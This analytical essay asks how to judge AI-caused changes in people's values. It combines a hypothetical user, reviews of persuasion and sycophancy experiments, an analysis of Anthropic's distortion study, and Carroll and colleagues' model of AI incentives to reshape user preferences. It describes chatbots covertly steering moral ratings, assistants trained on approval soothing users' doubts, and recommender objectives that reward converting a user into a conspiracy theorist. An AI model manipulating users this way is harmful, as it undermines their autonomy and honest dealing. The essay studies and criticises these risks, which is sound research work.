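Street argues against the view that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. In her view, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the attitudes people actually have. Evolution then can't have led us away from the moral facts in the same way, because it helped to make them. But an AI that changed everyone's attitudes might also change the moral facts. To judge such a change, Street's followers would have to say whose attitudes count, and from what time.

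Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments imply for AI alignment. Many proposals would have AI systems follow human preferences, but a debunking argument might show that some of those preferences, such as our bias towards our own species, are unjustified. If the most ambitious arguments are right that all our values are deeply and incurably mistaken, alignment is hopeless. We can't even tell an AI to follow the true morality, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. Dale and Saad don't accept this conclusion, and they regard arguments against all our values at once as arguably the least plausible kind.

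An AI might also apply such arguments to itself and conclude that the values its makers gave it are unjustified. Dale and Saad think it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little in response than too much, as long as their overseers can correct them later. A poor response could make a safe system dangerous, and even a good response wouldn't fix a system that was already dangerous.

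This reasoning applies only partly to people. A society that changes its values slowly is less likely to ruin itself by mistake, but it may also continue a cruel practice, such as beating servants, for another century.

### Does selection for approval break the symmetry?

The symmetry largely holds. Neither Maria chose what influenced her, and someone profited from each set of values. The old Maria's approval of her values was also weak evidence for them, because most people approve of how their parents raised them. If 90 of 100 people with a good upbringing approve of the values it gave them, and 70 of 100 with a bad one do too, approval raises the chance that an upbringing was good from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent. The shame she would once have felt about her future isn't much better evidence, because she would probably have felt it about an improvement too.

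But some of these influences shaped approval less directly than others. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and it left people with many desires they disapprove of. Parents want their children to approve of what they teach, but they are not very good at getting that approval. They lose their tempers, and teachers and friends contradict them. Many children grow up to reject much of what they learned at home.

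In history B, the training worked by removing Maria's unease, which was one of the few signs she had that something might be wrong. Ordinary upbringings rarely remove such unease so thoroughly, though some cults do.

Because the assistant was trained for approval, we have more reason to discount Maria's gladness about her new values than we do for most people. That doesn't make her old values more trustworthy, and her new ones may still be better. The reason for the discount is the training for approval, not the involvement of an AI. Without that training, Maria's gladness might be better evidence than that of a man whose father beat him whenever he disagreed.

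### Checks from outside

Yarandi (2023) discusses grey cases, in which learning where a belief came from makes a person worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person then has a practical reason to do something about the worry. Maria is probably in this position if she learns about the training.

By Vavova's standard, a good check shouldn't depend on the new values it is testing. Improved people must also pass it more often than corrupted people do. Suppose 80 of 100 improved people and 40 of 100 corrupted people would pass a check. Passing it would raise the probability that Maria has improved from 51 per cent to 68, and passing a second check of the same quality would raise it to 81. The second increase assumes that the checks are independent, so she shouldn't do both with the assistant's help.

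Maria might start with what she wrote before the change. She may now remember visiting her parents out of guilt, while an old letter to a friend describes how much she enjoyed it. Such records are useful because people tend to remember the past in ways that fit their present views, and choice-blindness experiments have found that people will defend choices they never made. An old letter can show that Maria's account of her change is false, or that she forgot her old reasons without ever answering them. But it can't show that those reasons were good, since a slaveholder's letters would also give reasons for slavery.

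Maria could also compare herself with people who haven't used an assistant. Suppose a town gives assistants to half its residents, chosen at random, and only they start visiting their parents less. This would be good evidence that the assistants caused the change, but not that the change was for the better. The residents without assistants may be judging the matter well, or they may never have heard a good argument for paid care. Like Cohen's twins, the two groups would differ because of what happened to them. Those without assistants may still notice things Maria has stopped looking for, such as how her mother behaves on Sundays when nobody visits.

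Another check is for Maria to hear the best case against her new values. Cohen considers the suggestion that people understand the case for a view most deeply in the community that holds it. That doesn't solve his puzzle, because the other side has a deep case too, but it does suggest that Maria should listen to someone who still visits every day and loves it, rather than ask her assistant for a summary. If one afternoon's conversation changes her mind, her new values probably depended on her not having had it. If it doesn't, that counts for something, but less if the assistant has already taught her an answer to everything, since Cohen's sisters had answers to everything too.

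Maria could stop using the assistant for two months. If her old sense of duty returned, her new values probably needed constant support from the assistant. But good values need support too, and a man who stops going to meetings for recovering alcoholics may start to think that one drink won't matter. If her new values survived, that would show only that they could last without the assistant, as bad values also can. In history C, where everyone around her changed too, a break from the assistant wouldn't get her away from the influence.

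Full disclosure means telling Maria how the company trained the assistant, what it rewarded and how the replies changed over the two years. If she then felt used and began to doubt her new values, her approval had depended partly on not knowing. If the news didn't bother her, the result would be hard to interpret, because she might have good reasons for her new values that don't depend on the assistant, or two years of reassurance might have left her unable to take such news seriously. Disclosure also requires the company to know what happened, and in history B nobody at the company was watching for it. Even a complete account couldn't show that the new values are wrong, as the baobab case illustrates.

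No single check is decisive, and Maria could fail one even after a real improvement. The checks are most useful together, especially when their results differ. If her old letters turn out to be full of guilt after all, but a month away brings back the wish to visit, she has learned something about both sets of values.

### Checks that need an early start

All these checks become weaker once nearly everyone has changed. People who read old letters may find the reasons in them quaint, as we might find a Victorian's reasons for not working on Sundays. Hardly anyone is left to serve as a comparison. People know the opposing case only from descriptions, some of which an assistant wrote. Someone who stops using the assistant for a month still spends that month among people with the same new values. When the company publishes its training methods, readers judge them by standards that those methods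 helped to form.

Vavova imagines an extreme version of this problem, in which every belief Cohen holds rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To judge independently whether he is wrong about it, he would have to set aside everything he believes, which would leave him nothing to judge with. Her principle therefore gives him no reason to revise. That seems fair, since he has no way to make the judgment. A society in the same position would also have no reason to doubt itself, but that would not make it more likely to be right. The more thoroughly people's values change, the harder it is for them to find evidence against the change.

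So people may have to set up the checks before the change. A town council that plans to give residents AI assistants could first ask the residents how often they visit their parents and why. It could hand out the assistants in two stages a year apart, so that the second group serves as a comparison during that year. It could decide in advance that a sharp fall in visits will prompt a public inquiry, and require the company to give an outside party a record of what it trained the assistants for. All this costs money, and the second group has to wait for something that may do them good. The comparison would also be imperfect, because residents without an assistant would still talk to neighbours who had one.

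A more serious objection is that checks designed today will reflect today's values. If a slaveholding town in 1800 had arranged to be warned about sharp changes in its morals, abolitionism might have been the first thing to set off the alarm. So the alarm should only trigger an inquiry, never an automatic reversal. The slaveholders would then have had to ask their neighbours why they had changed their minds, though they might well have ignored the answer.

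## What experiments and usage data show

Researchers have begun to test parts of Maria's story in experiments with real people. Most of these experiments last only minutes and measure opinions on particular questions, which usually change more easily than values. They still give some evidence on whether AI systems shift what people think is right, whether people notice, and whether they stand by their new views after learning how they formed them.

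### Five minutes about a bad manager

The most direct test of moral change is probably *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, an April 2026 preprint by Yue Teng and colleagues. Fifty-three young people at the University of Hong Kong read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again.

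In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot only made small talk, for example about whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. In the other four, it discussed the act under hidden instructions to move the rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5, the midpoint, and raise ratings below 5. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the same eight acts again.

The instructions told the chatbot to ask questions and offer considerations without revealing its aim. It would bring up foreseeable harm or the duties of a job to make a rating stricter, and someone's motives or the pressure they were under to make it milder. The instructions didn't require it to say anything false. A transcript might look much like history A, in which Maria checked the assistant's arguments, except that this chatbot stressed one side and hid that it was doing so.

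| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a milder view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in both directions and had not moved back after two weeks. But average ratings stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint, below it for acts people had judged mildly and well above it for acts they had judged harshly.

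The ratings are more informative here than the effect sizes, which express a change relative to how much people's answers vary. For the two-week rise in strictness, the abstract gives an effect size of 2.069 and the main text gives 2.269. Both seem very large for a rise of about one and a half points. One common formula, applied to the published averages and standard deviations, gives about 0.95. The differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, although the abstract describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks.

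### Was it persuasion or a drift to the middle?

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Suppose someone who usually thinks the manager's behaviour deserves a 6 gives it an 8 in a moment of irritation. Next time she will probably give a lower number, whatever anyone has told her, an effect called regression to the mean. Because she gave an 8, the experiment would have assigned her a chatbot arguing for leniency, and her lower second rating would have looked like the chatbot's doing.

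The small-talk rounds don't fully rule this out, because their ratings started near the midpoint on average, so falls among the high ratings and rises among the low ones could cancel out. In a supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute chat, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to move did. The immediate effect therefore holds up in this check, though only narrowly for the push towards leniency (p = 0.045, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

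The evidence for the two-week effect is weaker. For that period, the supplement compares only the second and third ratings. Between those ratings, high ratings in the small-talk rounds fell significantly without any persuasion, so the fall that the chatbot produced in five minutes may partly have happened anyway within two weeks. The supplement doesn't report the comparison needed to measure how much of the lasting change the chatbot caused, which is the change from first to third rating in persuaded and unpersuaded ratings that started equally high.

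The small talk is also a weak comparison because five minutes of thinking about the manager might moderate people's views even if the chatbot didn't push them in either direction. Someone who had rated his behaviour 8 might think of an excuse for him, and someone who had rated it 3 might think of the colleagues he passed over. Teng and colleagues argue that the chatbot's direction caused the change, because the same people became stricter about some acts and milder about others. But moderation could produce the same pattern, since the starting rating decided the direction except when it was exactly 5, in which case the direction was random. A better experiment would randomize the direction every time, so that the chatbot sometimes argued that an 8 should be a 9.

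It is also doubtful that these were changes in *values*. Participants rated the same eight acts each time, so the study doesn't show whether someone who became stricter about the manager would also be stricter about a football coach who picks his nephew. Participants also said how much punishment each person deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those answers was modest at first and gone two weeks later. The researchers point out that their instructions targeted immorality, not punishment. That is a reasonable explanation, but a changed standard of fairness would probably have affected both.

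Still, two weeks is a long time for the effect of a five-minute conversation to last. In the value-compass experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the shift had mostly reversed by the next task. Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had changed their opinions to match a group reverted within about three days, and suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human persuasion. That is possible, but their own experiment didn't compare the chatbot with human persuaders.

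### Opinions that people type themselves

Larger experiments have tested a subtler influence, in which the AI finishes people's sentences. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment, led by Maurice Jakesch, in which more than 1,500 people were asked to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society (Waldron, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). Some used a writing assistant biased for or against social media. Those who did were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

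A follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), tested subjects that people care about more, including standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's attitudes moved towards the position that the AI's suggestions favoured. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

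According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the biased suggestions shifted the views of people of all political leanings, and did so more than reading ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this happens because users write the biased view themselves, and people tend to believe what they have written. If that is right, an assistant can influence people without arguing with them. For example, Maria might ask it to help her write a message telling her mother that she can't come on Sunday. If it suggests a warm sentence about everyone needing rest and she accepts it, she has given that reason in her own name.

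An opinion on the death penalty is closer to a value than an opinion on social media, but it can still change because a person has changed her mind about a fact, such as whether executions deter murder. These experiments don't show which kind of change happened, and neither does most research on AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Someone who gives to a charity after such a conversation may have come to care about something new, or may have learned where to send money for a cause she already cared about.

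There is little evidence over longer periods. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with the language model GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, but those are beliefs about facts, not values. The month of daily conversations raised the share of people favouring AI for personal issues, but that is a preference. Teng and colleagues call for studies lasting months or years, and no published experiment seems to have followed people's values for that long.

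### Do people notice?

After each round of the Hong Kong experiment, participants rated how likeable and convincing they found the chatbot. They gave the persuader and the small-talker about the same ratings, and the researchers infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That inference is weak, because someone can like two conversation partners equally and still realise that one was arguing for something. The researchers don't report asking participants whether they thought the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

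The writing experiments give better evidence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most participants were unaware of the assistant's influence. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation.

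*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar failure with a chatbot much more like Maria's. Sycophantic AI flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Participants brought a personal problem to a chatbot instructed to warmly treat their actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. Warning labels changed how participants saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

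This suggests that a notice on the sign-up page would not have protected Maria in history B, where training on her ratings taught the assistant to soothe her guilt. She would learn from a general warning that the assistant may be biased, but not which of her thoughts came from it. She could believe the warning and still feel that her opinion about Sundays was her own. More specific information might work better, for example a list of the replies that training had favoured and the uncomfortable ones they had replaced.

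People also have poor insight into their own attitudes when AI isn't involved. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had not picked, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the wrong face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

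For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey on moral questions. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have rejected it. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

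In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues found that such reversals can last. They altered participants' answers to political questions, and the participants corrected only about half of the changes. When participants answered the same questions a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to give reasons for the altered answers. This fits the explanation of the writing experiments, since in both cases people argued for a view they had not started with.

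These experiments show that people can give sincere and sensible reasons for an attitude that those reasons didn't produce. So when Maria's friend asked about the change, her careful, fluent reply was not much evidence that she had reasoned her way to her new values. But a survey answer given a few minutes ago is very different from a duty someone has lived by for twenty years. If a stranger had told Maria, before her values changed, that she didn't think children owed their parents visits, she would surely have noticed the error.

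### Do people stand by the change?

As far as the paper reports, Teng and colleagues asked participants for ratings but did not ask whether they were glad of the change or would want to keep it. A participant whose rating in the manager case went from 3 to 5 might have said that the chatbot had helped her see the colleagues' side, or she might have been annoyed to learn of its hidden instructions. Either answer would have been more useful for judging the change than a more precise rating.

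The results of the 2023 writing experiment worried the researchers, so they later wrote to participants, explained the experiment and linked to a balanced overview of the arguments about social media. This debriefing was completed by 1,469 people, in a median time of 109 seconds, and 839 left comments on the study when invited to. The paper's account of the debriefing doesn't mention asking participants again what they thought of social media, or whether they stood by the opinion they had given. The researchers considered the shift in opinion "likely transient" and no greater than those that advertising ordinarily causes.

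Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias and then measured their attitudes, which comes closer to testing whether people endorse their changed views. These participants still held the shifted view. They may have considered it and decided it was right, or they may not have realised that the information applied to them. Since most people in these experiments didn't notice any influence, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

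*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which participants chose a book after an AI system had tried to steer them. They then decided whether to keep the book or take a cash bonus, once before the researchers explained the steering and once afterwards. The explanation lowered the chance of keeping the book by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the type of steering, and the smallest drop was not statistically significant.

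So nearly everyone who had wanted the book still wanted it after learning how they came to choose it. With money at stake, this was a real test of whether people stand by a choice after disclosure. But a reader can decide that a book looks good however she heard of it, and she loses little by keeping it. She might be more upset to learn that a company's training of its AI had changed what she thought she owed her mother, or she might defend the new value harder because more of her life now depended on it.

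### A search that could find only regret

To study AI's effects on people outside experiments, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, separates the potential for distortion from "actualised" distortion. For values, the potential exists when a user hands her moral judgements over to the AI. The distortion counts as actualised when the conversation contains evidence that her judgements shifted in a way she doesn't endorse.

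Severe potential for distortion was rare. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations for beliefs about reality, and the rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in ten thousand. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

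When people handed over their moral judgements, they usually asked the assistant for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. The assistant often gave one, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and saying who deserved better, and users seldom objected.

Actual distortion was rarer still. The researchers found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, about one in two thousand, and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some of the users whose actions were distorted had sent a message that the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in the whole sample.

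That last result is less reassuring than it sounds because of how they searched. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave to Claude Opus 4.5, which sorted the conversations. To count as actual value distortion, a conversation had to show that the user had taken on a value from the AI *and* later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. If the evidence was unclear, the model was to answer "unknown". A change that felt authentic to the user counted as moral learning. The instructions list relief about the new perspective and phrases such as "I've decided" in place of "you convinced me" among the signs of legitimate development.

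Maria felt relief, and she would certainly say that she had decided. In history B, the training rewarded exactly that relief. The instructions excluded corruption that the victim approves of, so it could not have appeared in the results, however common it was.

For beliefs about reality, the researchers could count a case without the user expressing regret. If a user came to believe that the police were secretly following him, the model could classify the belief as unfounded even though he was grateful for the help. Most users in that category continued to hold their beliefs. For values, the researchers had no agreed standard for judging a user wrong, and they didn't want to impose one because they hold that people must discover their values for themselves. That position is respectable, but it builds a version of the approval standard into the measurement, so the result can't be used to defend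 that standard.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that finding no cases doesn't show there were none, because a user may feel regret and never tell the AI, or may lose herself gradually and realise it only years later. That result also covers only the December sample. They report approval rates for actual value distortion in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, which implies that the search found some cases there.

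Those ratings cover more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and about 80 per cent were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with actual distortion of beliefs also scored above average, while those with actual distortion of values or actions scored well below it. The low scores aren't surprising, since the researchers had found those cases largely by looking for regret.

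The above-average ratings fit history B. But a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is not a considered view about one's values. Someone who gets a firm answer during a bad week may simply be grateful for it, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people will prefer. On prompts written to invite distortion, choosing replies by the model's scores didn't greatly change how often the replies were distorting. So high ratings for such conversations don't prove that training on ratings will produce more of them.

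Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the company, and one of its models classified the conversations. The conversations are rightly kept private, so outsiders have to trust the counts. However, several of the findings are unflattering to Anthropic, and people who checked a sample of conversations by hand usually came within one severity level of the model's rating. The instructions are public, so another company could run the same search on its own users, preferably after changing the rule about regret.

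### The experiment nobody has run

No study has yet randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI and tracked their values for a year or more. A four-week randomised trial of 981 people by Fang and colleagues in 2025 shows that researchers can assign chatbots to large groups for weeks, but it measured loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, not values.

Suppose a study recruits 3,000 adults with living parents. They first write down what they think they owe their parents and why, and the researchers ask the parents how often they see their children. The researchers then randomly assign each participant one of four assistants: one gives arguments on both sides, one leans gently towards more visiting, one leans gently towards less, and one avoids the subject. Because the assignment is random, the assistants probably caused any difference between the groups after a year. Asking participants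 about new cases, such as what a friend owes his grandmother, would help show whether their values had changed or only their habits.

The researchers then show each person what she wrote at the start, how her assistant leaned, and examples of its typical replies. They ask whether she stands by her present view, and ask again after two months without the assistant. Comparing the two groups, whose assistants leaned in opposite directions, would show how much people's approval depends on which way they were pushed. If nine in ten people in each group stood by their change, their approval would be almost no evidence of which change was better, because people would approve about equally often either way. If many more people stood by one change than the other, that would be some evidence about what careful people favour, though they could all be wrong.

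The study would have to question people who stopped using their assistant as well as those who kept using it. People who disliked how it was changing them would stop, so if the researchers counted only those who stayed, nearly everyone would seem to approve. A year's use might also be too short, since some people may regret a change only after an event such as a parent's death.

Consent is harder, because the researchers could tell participants that an assistant might try to influence their views on family, but not in which direction, or the experiment wouldn't work. Participants also can't consent on behalf of their parents, some of whom would get fewer visits because of a coin toss. In a milder version, the assistant could try to change how much people care about punctuality, where a mistake would harm hardly anyone. More people would agree to that, but they might give up a new opinion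 about punctuality much more easily than a new view of what they owe their parents.

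## What an AI should aim at when its user's values can change

The people who train Maria's assistant have to decide what the training will reward before they know how her values will change. Most of the six positions suggest an answer.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with a woman called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Like the wife of Parfit's young Russian, the assistant has to choose between the earlier request and the later one.

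Suppose the developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It might then learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would end up eating badly and be truly satisfied, though this outcome would once have horrified her. The case is like history B, with fast food in place of free Sundays.

### A score that the system can change

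Researchers often describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each step. The AI should find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total reward. For a chess program, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and nothing the program does can change what counts as a win.

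Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward stays fixed. They add the person's state of mind, written θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the AI does. We can write R(θ; s, a, s′) for the score that someone in state of mind θ gives to a step in which the AI takes action a and the world moves from state s to state s′. What happens next depends on

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

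which is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person's state of mind becomes θ′, given the present state, her present state of mind and the AI's action. So an action can change both the world and the person who scores it.

Different versions of one person may score the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the scores of every version the person could become. Someone then has to decide which versions' scores to use.

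An engineer can't avoid this decision by treating Maria's state of mind as one more fact about the world, because each step still needs a single reward, and the old and new Maria would give it different ones. Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process once someone has chosen how to score a whole series of steps, but making that choice is the hard part.

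### Three steps to a conspiracy theorist

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob gives −100 to any step in which the system shows him the theories, and the converted Bob gives it +100. We can take the scores for doing nothing from another example, which they call mathematically identical. There, the score is 10 before the change and −100 after it.

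Recommender systems usually add up clicks as they come in, so the user's preferences at each step determine that step's score. Suppose a user, Bob, starts in his natural state.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after two steps | Total after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the theories | −100 | +100 | +100 | 0 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A system leaves Bob alone if it plans two steps ahead but converts him if it plans three. Over a hundred steps, converting him yields 9,800, compared with 1,000 for leaving him alone.

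The natural Bob could give a score much lower than −100 to reflect how much he hates the idea and prevent the change, but the converted Bob could then raise his own score to make the change worthwhile again, and so on. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Adding the scores together also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

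They also prove a more general result for cases with one possible change, which is permanent. Suppose the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. Then a system that adds up her scores as they come in and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, whether the change is good or bad.

Having an AI plan less far ahead helps only partly. It rules out influence that takes many steps or brings results late, but it also makes the AI overlook long-term harms. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but leaves the reader disillusioned, so a system that considers only the next step will keep serving it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

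### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores they use. With θ₀ for Bob's state of mind at the start and θ₃ for his state of mind after three steps, the three simplest are:

- **Real-time:** R(θ₀; step 1) + R(θ₁; step 2) + R(θ₂; step 3)
- **Final:** R(θ₃; step 1) + R(θ₃; step 2) + R(θ₃; step 3)
- **Initial:** R(θ₀; step 1) + R(θ₀; step 2) + R(θ₀; step 3)

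The table applies all eight to Bob over three steps, again starting from his natural state. The matches with the six positions are approximate.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Nearest position | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His own at each step | Later approval, collected as he goes | Converts him (100 against 30) |
| Final | His own at the end | Later approval | Converts him (300 against 30) |
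| Initial | His own at the start | Earlier values | Leaves him alone (30 against −300) |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at each step without the AI | Process | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | His own at each step, but the AI may not alter how he would have changed without it | Process | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | His own now, for the next step only | None | Leaves him alone |
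| Privileged | Those of one chosen version of him | Ideal reflection, or better values | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version he could become | None | Leaves him alone |

The final objective is even more dangerous than the real-time one because it ignores Bob's original objection. One step is enough to make converting him worthwhile, since the converted Bob rates that step +100 and the natural Bob rates inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles this objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when flattery in the reply may already have affected them.

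Both objectives can also reward an AI for creating adaptive preferences like the fox's. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player can carry onions or deliver soups, and comes to enjoy whichever she does more. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who loves carrying onions can get more enjoyment. Her robot partner therefore has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions.

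### Why the cautious objectives also fail

The initial objective can lock Bob into the preferences he has when the system learns them, even though it looks safe when it leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system will keep showing him theories, and if he somehow lost interest, it would convert him again. Asking him every year what he wants might not help, because each time he might ask for more of the same.

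Suppose the player in the cooking game at first cares only about delivering soups. A robot that served her initial preferences would try to stop her from ever carrying an onion, in case she came to like doing so.

An AI that pursues the initial objective can also change the preferences that objective is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never tries on his own. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet he hates it and scores every further step as a poet at −10. By his initial scores, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one for as long as it can.

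Using the scores Derek would have had without the AI gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition. Under the constrained objective, the AI does leave him alone, because it may not alter how his preferences develop. But the same rule would forbid a tutor from getting a bored student to love chemistry. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this objective allows is doing nothing.

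The privileged objective uses the scores of one version of the person. Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example. Someone has to pick the right version, and picking the ambitious Derek produces the same unhappy poet. If the right version is a fully informed Derek who will never exist, nobody can collect his scores.

ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person likes its results at least as much as what would happen if the AI did nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This avoids having to say which kinds of influence are legitimate.

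The drawback is that the system often cannot act. Each time it shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the natural Bob rates that step 110 points below inaction, so only inaction is acceptable.

Unanimity doesn't guarantee that the AI changes values by decent means either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because, by the paper's scores, every version of Charlie does at least as well as under inaction. Carroll and colleagues consider the result hard to assess. People who care about how a change comes about would probably object to frightening him.

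None of the eight objectives matches the view that the legitimacy of a value change depends on who has power over it. The model includes only one person and one AI, so it leaves out Maria's mother and the company that trains the AI. Carroll and colleagues think the model could be extended to the combined preferences of a society. But a combined score wouldn't show who could have objected to a change, or whether anyone would have listened.

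### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Diana is lying on the couch, tired. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She rates a nudge at −100 when she is tired but at +100 when she is energised, even for times when she will be tired and won't want it.

Diana's example has the same actions, scores and transitions as Bob's, and only the labels differ. An objective that uses only this mathematical structure must therefore treat the two cases alike. Under such an objective, if the system should leave Bob alone, the trainer should also leave Diana on the couch. Anyone who thinks that the trainer should nudge Diana but that nobody should convert Bob can't get both answers from it.

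Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has one correct answer, the mathematical structure alone may not identify it. Some people will think nudging Diana is paternalistic, and for them the two cases don't conflict. But the slaveholder could have the same scores, with −100 for each visit from his Quaker neighbour before he changes his mind and +100 afterwards. An objective that protects Bob from conspiracy theories would also stop the neighbour from changing the slaveholder's mind.

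Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the morally relevant information and express it in people's scores. This matters most for general-purpose assistants. The developers of an exercise app can decide that nudging is fine, but an assistant that people consult about anything needs a rule that also works in cases nobody foresaw.

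The reply works well for Bob because conspiracy theories are usually false and much of his change is in his factual beliefs. If someone corrected those beliefs, he would probably stop wanting the theories. Maria may have no false beliefs to correct. To call her change corruption or progress, we need more than her scores before and after. We might need to know, for example, how her assistant influenced her or what her parents lost.

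### What counts as doing nothing?

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that takes no action. The comparison is clear enough for a personal trainer that can stay silent, but less clear for a news feed, which has to show something. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

History C makes the comparison even harder, because everyone around Maria changes. If her own assistant did nothing, she would still gradually stop visiting her parents. If it gave her the best arguments for visiting, it might slow this change, and would then count as influencing her. The constrained objective would forbid that influence, even if other people's assistants had caused the "natural" change.

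The model also assumes that we know each version's scores and how every action would change the person, which nobody does. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their negative conclusion, since choosing an objective is hard even with perfect knowledge of the scores. They are right about the general problem. But the model's θ also combines values with beliefs, moods and even tiredness, and a system that could separate values from moods might at least avoid mistaking Diana's tiredness for one of her values.

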